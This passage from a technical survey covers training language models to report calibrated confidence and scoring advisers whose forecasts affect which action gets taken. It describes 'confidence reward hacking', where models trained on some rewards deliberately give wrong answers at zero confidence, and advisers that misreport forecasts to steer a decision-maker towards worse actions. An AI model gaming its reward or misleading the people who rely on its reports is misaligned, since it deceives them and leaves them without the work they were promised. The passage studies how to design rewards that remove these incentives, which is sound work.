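which rises with $p$. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right now earns 0.36 on average, one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, and "banana" earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting that answer's true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence. They used GRPO but omitted the division by the group's standard deviation. The main training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The HotpotQA test questions had both paragraphs. They also tested the model on six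 out-of-distribution datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
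| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The separate confidence model did nearly as well, but it required running a second 7-billion-parameter model alongside the first.

Outside the training distribution, RLCR was still the best method in the table, but its calibration error of 0.21 is large enough that a decision-maker couldn't rely on a stated "80%" for an unfamiliar kind of question. Averages over several datasets can also hide differences between them. On the common-sense questions, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because it states 85% to 100% confidence on everything and happened to be right about 90% of the time there.

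Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. RLCR reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with practically the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate confidence model also had an error of 0.10, and it was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

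A short round of supervised training on 500 written analyses closed that gap, but accuracy outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. This was partly because the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently a pattern carried over from the mathematics problems. Adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

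In at least one model, most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to write about its doubts. When Damani and colleagues removed the written analysis from the RLCR model at test time, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. Gains also varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

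The model's stated confidences in different answers to the same question can add up to more than 1, even when only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to such questions and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The total stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model could be confident in two answers that contradict each other.

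### When a deliberate error pays

Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence because this earns more reward than an honest attempt. They consider any reward that gives $f(q)$ for a correct answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence, and work out which choices of $f$ and $g$ remove the incentive to do this.

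The reward must first be proper. For smooth $f$ and $g$, this means that $p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$ for every $p$, with $f$ never falling and $g$ never rising as confidence increases. The second requirement is that a better chance of being right must never lower the expected reward. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p),$$

and because the terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel, its slope is simply

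$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

The gap between $f$ and $g$ can only widen as confidence rises, so it is smallest at a confidence of 0. A developer therefore needs to check only one point, where a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one:

$$f(0) \ge g(0).$$

At zero confidence, the Brier score alone gives $-1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails the test that a correct answer must score at least as high as a wrong one. RLCR gives 0 for both and only just passes, so any heavier Brier penalty fails. The logarithmic score gives minus infinity for a correct answer at zero confidence, so no finite bonus for correctness is enough unless the developer limits the range of confidences.

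Comparing the expected rewards for an honest attempt under three reward functions shows what failure means in practice. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all three.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
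| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the doubled penalty, the expected reward is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative below $p = 0.5$, so the model gets more reward by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong. With the full logarithmic score, it gets more reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 0.65.

These break-even points differ from the points at which $V$ starts to rise. Under the doubled penalty, $V$ is lowest at $p = 0.25$ and rises from there. A model with a 0.4 chance of being right therefore gains a little by improving to 0.45, but gains more by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The direction of training probably depends on which outputs the model samples. If some are "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, they will outscore the honest attempts and become more common, but the policy gradient can't reinforce such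 outputs if the model never produces them.

### Hacking in practice

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller open model, with many such rewards. They used two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two of the source texts removed at random. They did not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives some of the accuracies as percentages.

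| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness, full logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |

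The Brier score and the logarithmic score, each used alone, destroyed accuracy everywhere. The two rewards that only partly favour giving up had much less uniform effects. On DeepMath, both reduced accuracy to almost nothing, even on easy questions. On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up mainly when it is unlikely to be right. Some of its final outputs were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might attribute the drop to hard data.

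On BigMath, the doubled penalty did no visible harm, even though the model gets only a third of the hard questions right and, in theory, would earn more reward by giving up on many of them. Tan and colleagues do not establish when hacking appears. One possible reason for the BigMath result is that the incentive depends on the model's chance of being right after it has finished reasoning, and in mathematics that chance may often be close to 0 or 1. At a chance of 0.05, an honest attempt earns on average only 0.045 less than giving up. The largest average loss is 0.125, at a chance of 0.25.

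Damani and colleagues had also found that models do not always exploit a hackable reward. They used the full logarithmic score with a correctness bonus in two experiments. In the first, a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. It learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero, while RLCR reached 34.4%. In the second, they trained on the HotpotQA questions from their main experiment, and accuracy was 59.5%, close to RLCR's 62.1%.

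The second experiment showed no sign of hacking, but the test could have missed some. Two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one of the two relevant paragraphs. All the HotpotQA test questions had both, so a model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing would still have scored well. The trained model's accuracy on the six other datasets was 53.6%, almost the same as with the correctness reward alone, which is some evidence against a general habit of giving up.

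Reducing the logarithmic score's weight and keeping confidences away from 0 can make it safe. Tan and colleagues allowed 101 confidence values, the lowest of which was 1/202, and multiplied the score by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. A correct answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0 and a wrong one slightly less, so the model never earns more by giving up. On all four datasets, accuracy with this reward was close to accuracy with a reward for correctness alone.

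Passing the test at zero confidence doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that passes gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. On DeepMath, it brought accuracy on the easy questions down to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness alone. The test ensures that better answers earn more reward, but doesn't set how much more. Under this reward, raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the expected reward by 0.10, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.20 under correctness alone. This weaker incentive may partly explain the lower accuracy.

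### Training only the confidence

Damani and colleagues also tested a way to stop the calibration reward from influencing the answer. They started from a model trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the tokens of the analysis and the confidence. This is much like the gradient mask that Singh and colleagues used for football forecasts. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. On the other datasets, the error was 0.25, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs have become too uniform, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

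This experiment was partly modelled on Rewarding Doubt, a method that Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its reward is the logarithmic score of the model's confidence in its own answer. The program clips the confidence and rescales the reward to lie between $-1$ and 1.

Stangel and colleagues describe this as a betting game, in which a higher confidence is a larger bet on the answer. Before rescaling, moving from a confidence of 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.59 if the answer is right and loses 1.61 if it is wrong, so the move raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 0.73. At a confidence of $q$, a tiny increase gains $1/q$ per unit if the answer is right and loses $1/(1-q)$ if it is wrong. This raises the expected reward as long as $q$ is below the true chance of being right, so the model should raise its confidence to that chance and no further.

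*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a system for diagnosing abdominal pain. The system has two agents that share one language model. The hypothesis agent, which is the adviser, reads what is known about the patient, names the most likely of four diseases and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent, which is the decision-maker, reads the same information plus the hypothesis and confidence, then either orders another test or makes the final diagnosis.

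Training cycles through three phases. In one, the hypothesis agent learns from the correct diagnoses through supervised training that skips the confidence token. In another, it learns to state its confidence using the Rewarding Doubt reward. In the third, the decision agent learns which tests to order through reinforcement learning, with a reward that accounts for both the correctness of the final diagnosis and the cost of tests. The patients are real cases from hospital records, so the correct diagnosis is available whichever tests the decision agent orders. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that this training improved diagnoses and lowered testing costs.

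The confidence phase has the same loophole as any pure score. With four possible diseases, the hypothesis agent can often name one that the patient plainly doesn't have, give it a confidence of 0, and still score well. The supervised phase counteracts this, and alternating between the phases seems to have been enough to prevent a collapse, but the reward itself doesn't rule one out. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also use GRPO for this phase. If they kept its division by the standard deviation, the confidences will have drifted towards the extremes for patients on whom all the sampled hypotheses agreed, because those samples share one outcome.

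### Penalties set by an abstention threshold

Kalai and colleagues approached the problem from the design of exams. In their scheme, which Tan and colleagues call the behavioural calibration framework, the instructions state a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

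on average, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right would lose 0.6 on average by answering, and one with a 0.8 chance would gain 0.2. The model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below, whatever the threshold. It never has to state a number.

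A single fixed threshold teaches the model only whether each answer's chance of being correct is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a similar scheme, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they asked this model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. They add that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, which would keep it from getting better at them.

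If the thresholds vary, though, the scheme turns into a scoring rule. Suppose the model answers and states a confidence $q$, and the program then plays the exam at every threshold, counting the answer as given when $t < q$ and as an abstention otherwise. With a weight $w(t)$ on each threshold, the rewards are

$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at zero confidence, so the model never gains by giving up. Equal weights give the pair $q$ and $q + \ln(1-q)$, the reward that lowered accuracy on DeepMath. The weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ give $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which is RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions has this form, except that constants may be added to $f$ and $g$, provided the constant added to $f$ is at least as large as the one added to $g$.

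This construction gives developers a range of safe rewards that differ in which errors of confidence they tolerate. Putting more of the weight on low thresholds makes overconfidence relatively cheap, and shifting it towards high thresholds makes it expensive. Tan and colleagues define two families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, both of which approach RLCR as $k$ shrinks to 0. As $k$ grows, the first approaches the plain correctness reward and the second approaches the pair with equal weights. All these rewards run from 0 for a hopeless question to 1 for a certain one, so their losses are comparable. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected losses are:

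| Reward | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Equal weights | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All but the first are strictly proper, so the differences matter only for a model that can't learn its exact chance of being right. On BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone was the most overconfident, followed closely by the one trained with Overconfidence-1000. RLCR and equal weights gave good calibration. The order was similar for most other datasets and models, except Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the output format.

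A developer may want the model to give up on questions where a guess would do harm. Tan and colleagues propose doing this by subtracting $f(t)$ from the reward for correct answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones, where $t$ is the intended threshold. But the threshold in their theorem is the point where $V$ starts to rise, not the break-even point. With RLCR and $t = 0.3$, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $(p - 0.3)^2$, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0.09. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if $p$ is above 0.6, so the model would have an incentive to abandon many questions that the developer wanted it to try. Setting $t$ to 0.15 gives a break-even point of 0.3. It is simpler to keep RLCR unchanged and give a reward of 0.09 for an explicit "I don't know", since $p^2$ exceeds 0.09 exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.3.

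### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with a confidence of 0.4 leaves the decision-maker guessing about the other 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to a model that gives $K$ different answers in one output, each with its own confidence. With $a_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is correct and $a_i = 0$ if not, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - a_i)^2.$$

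The first sum counts the correct answers, while the second averages the Brier penalties. Each answer therefore carries only $1/K$ of the usual penalty, and the expected reward for an honest answer is $p - p(1-p)/K$. With three answers, a correct one at zero confidence still earns 2/3 and a wrong one earns 0, so this reward is further from being hackable than RLCR's. However, miscalibration also lowers the reward less, relative to wrong answers.

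The experiments used Qwen3-8B with three answers per question, on three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and must name conditions from a list of plausible diagnoses. The modified HotpotQA has one right answer per question, with evidence withheld. MBPP tasks require short programs, which can usually be written in several ways. In the table, the result before each arrow is for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, and the result after it is for one set of three answers from a model trained on the new reward.

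| | DDXPlus | Modified HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per set of three | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| Calibration error of that answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens used | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

(The single answer is one of the three samples for the ordinary model and the first in the set for the other.)

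The sets contain more correct answers, and they take half the text or less because the model reasons once instead of three times. But on DDXPlus the first answer is right much less often, so a clinic that wants one diagnosis would do better with the ordinary model. An answer there counts as correct if it appears on the reference list of plausible conditions. A calibrated 40% for tuberculosis is therefore the chance that tuberculosis belongs on the list, which may be much higher than the chance that the patient has it.

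Calibration worsened on the modified HotpotQA. The right answer was among the model's three for only 27% of the questions, so the three confidences should add up to about 0.27 on average. But the model strongly tended to make them add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right, and training didn't remove this tendency. The reward favours lower totals on such questions, but a policy gradient can only reinforce what the model samples, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* attributes the failure to a lack of exploration. Yaldiz and colleagues had the same exploration problem with decision tokens.

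## Scoring forecasts when only one action is taken

A model that answers a question and then rates its confidence can raise its score by choosing an answer that is easy to rate. An adviser that forecasts the outcomes of several possible actions can similarly raise its score by influencing which forecast gets scored. The decision-maker relies on the adviser's report to choose an action, and only the chosen action has a visible outcome.

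### A lie that nobody checks

In the earlier example of Wang and Pfeiffer's two urns, a red ball has raised the probability for urn A from 0.5 to 2/3, while urn B is still at its prior of 0.7. The decision-maker opens the urn with the higher reported probability, and the adviser's reward is the logarithmic score of its report on that urn minus the score of the urn's prior.

Honest reports lead to B and earn nothing. If the adviser reports anything below 2/3 for B, the decision-maker opens A, and the expected reward is

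$$\frac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{0.5} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.5} \approx 0.057.$$

Because nobody opens B, reports of 0.66 and 0.01 for B earn the same reward. The adviser could also leave its report for B unchanged and exaggerate its report for A. Reporting 0.71 for A earns 0.052, which is slightly less because the exaggerated report is scored.

The two lies differ more when a second adviser reports after the first and is rewarded for how much it improves on the first report. Suppose both advisers have the same evidence. If the first reported 0.6 for B, the second can raise it back to 0.7. The decision-maker then opens B, the second adviser earns 0.022, and the first loses the same amount. But if the first reported 0.71 for A, the second earns nothing by restoring the honest 2/3, because the decision-maker then opens B, and the second adviser has not changed the forecast for B.

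Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to formalise this problem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, repeat an example of theirs. The true chances of success are 0.8 and 0.75, and the current forecasts are 0.8 and 0.3. An adviser that corrects the second forecast to 0.75 earns nothing, but one that overshoots to 0.81 gets the second action chosen and earns about 0.20 under a form of the Brier score. (Chen and Kash print 0.15, but their formula gives 0.199.)

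An adviser can even gain by steering the decision-maker towards an action it knows is worse than anyone thinks. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but the adviser knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If it reports this, the company picks wind, and the adviser earns nothing because it had nothing to add about wind. If it also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, and the adviser earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

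### When a single adviser stays honest

The urn example depends on subtracting the prior's score. Without the subtraction, the adviser earns $2qy - q^2$ for its report $q$ on the opened urn. An honest report has an expected reward of $p^2$, which is 0.49 if the decision-maker opens B and 0.44 if it opens A. The adviser therefore does best by reporting honestly and letting the decision-maker open B.

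Othman and Sandholm found this rule for a single adviser whose decision-maker always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash call such a rule quasi-strictly proper. The adviser maximizes its expected score by leading the decision-maker to the best action and accurately reporting that action's chance of success. Its forecasts for the other actions can be wrong as long as they are lower than its forecast for the action taken.

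The ordinary Brier reward, $-(q-y)^2$, doesn't have this property, although it differs from $2qy - q^2$ only by the term $y^2$. That term doesn't affect the adviser's incentives when its report can't influence the outcome, but here the report helps decide which urn's outcome is scored. Suppose the posteriors of two urns are 0.7 and 0.1. If the adviser reports honestly, the decision-maker opens the better urn, and the expected Brier reward is $-0.21$. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for the better urn, the decision-maker opens the other one, and the expected reward is $-0.09$. The adviser gains by steering the decision-maker towards the worse urn because its type is easier to predict. To prevent this, the expected score of an honest report has to rise with the chance of success, but for the Brier and logarithmic scores it is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends.

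Subtracting the prior's score from $2qy - q^2$ brings back the original problem, because the adviser then expects 0 from B and 0.028 from A. Markets pay for improvement so that the total payment doesn't grow with the number of participants, and Chen and Kash warn that paying each trader for its whole forecast could become expensive. This isn't a concern for a developer training a single adviser, since the reward is only a number.

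### Why every action needs some chance

Othman and Sandholm also proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper score. The result extends to any rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability, as Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* for markets with several advisers. Suppose the final reports rule out action $k$, and two advisers hold the same beliefs about every other action but different beliefs about $k$. Any given report earns both the same expected reward, because the outcome of $k$ is never observed. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

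(With a single adviser, whose own report determines the choice, some rules that occasionally exclude an action can still be strictly proper. Chen and colleagues prove that they exclude an action only for a vanishingly thin set of forecasts, so the exception has little practical use.)

Randomising the choice is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Chen and Kash worked out every proper score for a single adviser under any decision rule. Let $q_a$ be the reported chance of success for action $a$, let $d_a(q)$ be the resulting probability that the decision-maker takes it, and let $G$ be a convex function of all the reports, with slope $G_a$ in the direction of $q_a$. For an action that has some chance, the score can take the form

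$$S_a(q,y) = G(q) - \sum_b q_b\,G_b(q) + \frac{y\,G_a(q)}{d_a(q)}.$$

The score averaged over actions and outcomes is a plane that touches $G$ at the report, so honest reporting is optimal for the same reason as with ordinary scoring rules.

The guarantee no longer holds if the adviser is rewarded for improving on an earlier forecast. In Chen and Kash's example, the decision-maker takes each of two actions with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, and the adviser's score is strictly proper for that rule. The current forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and both are correct, so the adviser should leave them unchanged. Yet it gains 0.005 by changing both to 0.75, because this alters the decision-maker's choice in a way that lowers the earlier forecast's expected score. The decision-maker then can't tell from the forecasts which action is better. Chen and Kash conclude that adding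 randomness is "not a panacea" and leave open whether any randomised rule works in a market.

### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* answers that question with a short construction. The decision-maker draws action $a$ with probability $d_a$, observes the outcome $y_a$, and pays $s(q_a, y_a)/d_a$, where $s$ is any strictly proper score. The expected reward is

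$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(q_a,y_a)]}{d_a} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[s(q_a,y_a)].$$

Because the probabilities cancel, the adviser's expected reward is the same as if the decision-maker opened every urn and scored every report. The adviser can still change which urn the decision-maker opens, but this no longer affects its expected reward. The probabilities also cancel for the prior's score, so it is safe to reward the adviser for its improvement on the prior, provided that the division applies to the whole difference between the two scores.

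In the two-urn example, suppose the decision-maker opens the urn with the higher report 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. The adviser's expected rewards are:

| Decision rule and score | Honest reports | B reported at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the better-looking urn | 0 | 0.057 |
| Open it 90% of the time, no division | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Open it 90% of the time, with division | 0.057 | 0.035 |

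The last row shows a loss of 0.022 from lying, which is the relative entropy between 0.7 and 0.6. The middle row shows that randomising without the division barely reduces the incentive to lie.

Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they neglect the others. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the marked question's score by that chance, each question is worth the same to the students on average.

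The adviser doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. The decision-maker can read the reports, choose any probabilities above zero, and divide by them afterwards, as long as the division uses the true values. If a developer caps the multiplier at 5 to avoid extreme rewards, then under a 90/10 rule the score for the lower-ranked urn counts only half on average. Honest reports earn 0.028, while reporting 0.66 for B earns 0.055, because that report moves A into the higher rank, where A's score counts in full. A decision-maker who agrees to open the lower-ranked urn 10% of the time, but refuses on half of those occasions, creates much the same incentive.

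Random choice is still a standard tool. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists it, along with proxies and competition between advisers, among the mechanisms for rewarding advice that affects actions.

### The price of random choice

The decision-maker must sometimes take the action that looks worse. With a 90/10 rule, it loses on average a tenth of the difference between the two urns' posteriors. That is a third of a percentage point when they are 0.7 and 2/3, but seven points when they are 0.9 and 0.2. In *Decision Markets Implementations*, Wang (2023) gives the example of a doctor choosing between two treatments, where picking the one with the worse forecast seems unethical. Similarly, a manager who uses forecasts to hire one of two programmers would have to be willing to hire the slower one. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe a promise to act this way and consider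 this a serious obstacle to using decision markets.

The other cost is noise. The multiplier for an action is $1/d$ when the decision-maker takes the action and 0 when it doesn't. Its average is 1, and its variance is

$$d\cdot\frac{1}{d^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{d} - 1,$$

which is 9 at a probability of 0.1 and 99 at 0.01. The adviser gets feedback on that action in only one round out of 10 or 100, so it needs roughly 10 or 100 times as many rounds to learn to forecast it equally well.

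Feedback on B is rare, and it also changes the adviser's reward by a large amount when it arrives. Suppose the decision-maker opens B with a probability of 0.01, and the adviser reports a 0.6 chance that B is good instead of the correct 0.7. If the decision-maker opens B and it is bad, the adviser earns 28.8 more than it would have by reporting 0.7. If B is good, it earns 15.4 less. On average, the wrong report loses 2.2 when the decision-maker opens B, but a batch with one or two such rounds could easily reinforce it.

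Reducing one cost therefore increases the other. In a market that pays real money, the worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the probabilities from a budget. For each action, the decision-maker takes the largest possible payment before the multiplier and divides it by the budget. The result is that action's minimum probability, and the decision-maker's favourite gets all the remaining probability. In the urn example, the largest payment for A before the multiplier is $\ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.288$, so the decision-maker has to open A at least 14.4% of the time with a budget of 2, and at least 1.4% with a budget of 20. The budget limits what the decision-maker can pay but not what the adviser can lose. With a budget of 2, the adviser loses 2.8 if the decision-maker opens A and finds a bad urn.

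With a trained adviser, unlike a human expert, the decision-maker needs to randomise only while rewards are still changing the adviser's weights. Once training ends, the decision-maker can always take the action that looks best, because the adviser no longer learns from the result. In a simulator, the developer can avoid the problem altogether by trying every action. The need to randomise therefore mainly affects advisers that learn from real decisions, and it lasts as long as they keep learning.

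### Baselines that depend on the chosen action

A baseline that varies with the chosen action can undo the correction. In an ordinary policy gradient, the baseline must not depend on the sampled report. When the report influences which urn is chosen, a baseline that depends on the urn depends indirectly on the report.

Let $b_a$ be the baseline for action $a$. If the program subtracts it after the division, the average amount subtracted is $\sum_a d_a b_a$. The adviser can reduce this amount by steering the decision-maker towards actions with a low baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average logarithmic score that each urn's prior would earn, $-0.693$ for A and $-0.611$ for B. With a 90/10 rule, honest reports make the average baseline $-0.619$. Reporting 0.6 for B lowers it to $-0.685$, which adds 0.066 to the adviser's average advantage, much more than the 0.022 it loses in average score.

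The remedy is to subtract the baseline before dividing, so that the reward is

$$\frac{s(q_a,y_a) - b_a}{d_a}.$$

The average subtraction is then $\sum_a b_a$, which doesn't depend on the choice. Wang and Pfeiffer treat the previous report's score this way. Their additional baseline depends only on the adviser's evidence, so they can subtract it outside the division.

The same problem affects a baseline that depends on the outcome, although such a baseline is safe and useful when the report can't influence what happens. An adviser with a posterior of 2/3 scores $-0.405$ for a good urn and $-1.099$ for a bad one. If the program subtracts these values after the division, the adviser's average advantage rises by 0.007 for every percentage point by which it lowers the chance of opening a good urn, so it would learn to steer the decision-maker towards bad urns.

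A developer might also sample several reports for the same evidence and compare each reward only with the rewards of samples that led to the same urn. This reduces noise, but it also removes any difference in average reward between urns. With the $2qy - q^2$ score, that difference was the adviser's only reason to let the decision-maker open the better urn.

### Training with random choice

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the divided score on untrained advisers, whose weights start at random values from a standard normal distribution. The log-odds of each round's two priors come from a normal distribution. With two urns, an adviser has six inputs, three for each urn, and 12 weights, because each of its two reports can use all six inputs. In a correct adviser, the report for urn A gives A's inputs the weights from Bayes' rule and B's inputs zero weight. The decision-maker follows the 90/10 rule, and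 the reward is the improvement in logarithmic score divided by the probability of choosing the urn that was opened.

The study compared two ways of giving advisers evidence from 3, 5, 9 or 15 balls drawn from an urn. In the centralised version, one adviser sees all the balls. In the distributed version, each adviser sees one ball and revises the report it receives before passing it on. Honest advisers can combine their evidence exactly in the distributed version, because the balls are independent draws once the urn's type is fixed. Each adviser can treat the incoming report as a prior and add its own ball's contribution to the log-odds.

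Both versions learned to report close to the Bayesian posterior, and their weights settled near the correct values. The decision-maker found good urns about equally often with either version, but less often than a Bayesian with access to all the balls. Wang and Pfeiffer attribute the shortfall to the 10% of rounds in which the decision-maker deliberately opens the lower-ranked urn.

As the number of balls grew, the centralised adviser needed more rounds to reach a squared error below 0.005, while the distributed advisers showed no such trend. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that when one adviser sees many balls, the prior contributes relatively little to the report, so the adviser is slow to learn the weight on the prior. This doesn't show that distributed training takes less computation, because in each round 15 distributed advisers make 15 updates while the centralised adviser makes one.

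The distributed version also lets each adviser keep its evidence private, which could matter if the advisers belonged to different companies with confidential customer data. The urn problem provides little of this privacy, because an adviser that raises the log-odds for urn A by $\ln 2$ must have drawn a red ball. With richer evidence, many different observations could lead to the same change in the report.

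### Always opening the better-looking urn

Wang and Pfeiffer then removed the randomness, so the decision-maker always opened the urn with the higher report. The adviser was rewarded for how much its report for that urn improved on the prior. They first trained a single adviser with one ball. In most runs, it learned nearly the same weights as under the 90/10 rule, even though misreporting would have earned a higher reward. In other runs, it learned to report urn A accurately but underreport B after a red ball from A, and to do the reverse after a red ball from B.

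No adviser learned to do this after a blue ball, although it would pay just as well. A blue ball from urn A lowers its posterior from 0.5 to 1/3. By symmetry, the adviser has as much to gain from this evidence as from a red ball, provided that the decision-maker opens A. But to achieve this, it has to push B from 0.7 to below 1/3 instead of just below 2/3. In log-odds, that is a change of 1.54 instead of 0.15. The expected rewards show the difficulty:

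| Report for B | After a red ball from A | After a blue ball from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.68 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.057 | −0.022 |
| 0.50 | 0.057 | −0.082 |
| 0.35 | 0.057 | −0.253 |
| 0.30 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that the adviser did not learn to lie after a blue ball because small lies reduce its expected reward. A lie too small to change the choice only makes the report on the opened urn less accurate. Policy gradients improve the adviser in small steps, so training tends to reverse a change towards lying as soon as the reward falls. After a red ball, only a narrow range of lies lowers the reward, and the loss is small. After a blue ball, the range is wider and the loss is larger.

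Sampling noise also matters, because training can reward a lie only if the adviser tries it. In this example, if the log-odds of each report vary around the honest value with a standard deviation of 0.2, the adviser will put A ahead of B in about 29% of samples after the red ball and almost never after the blue ball.

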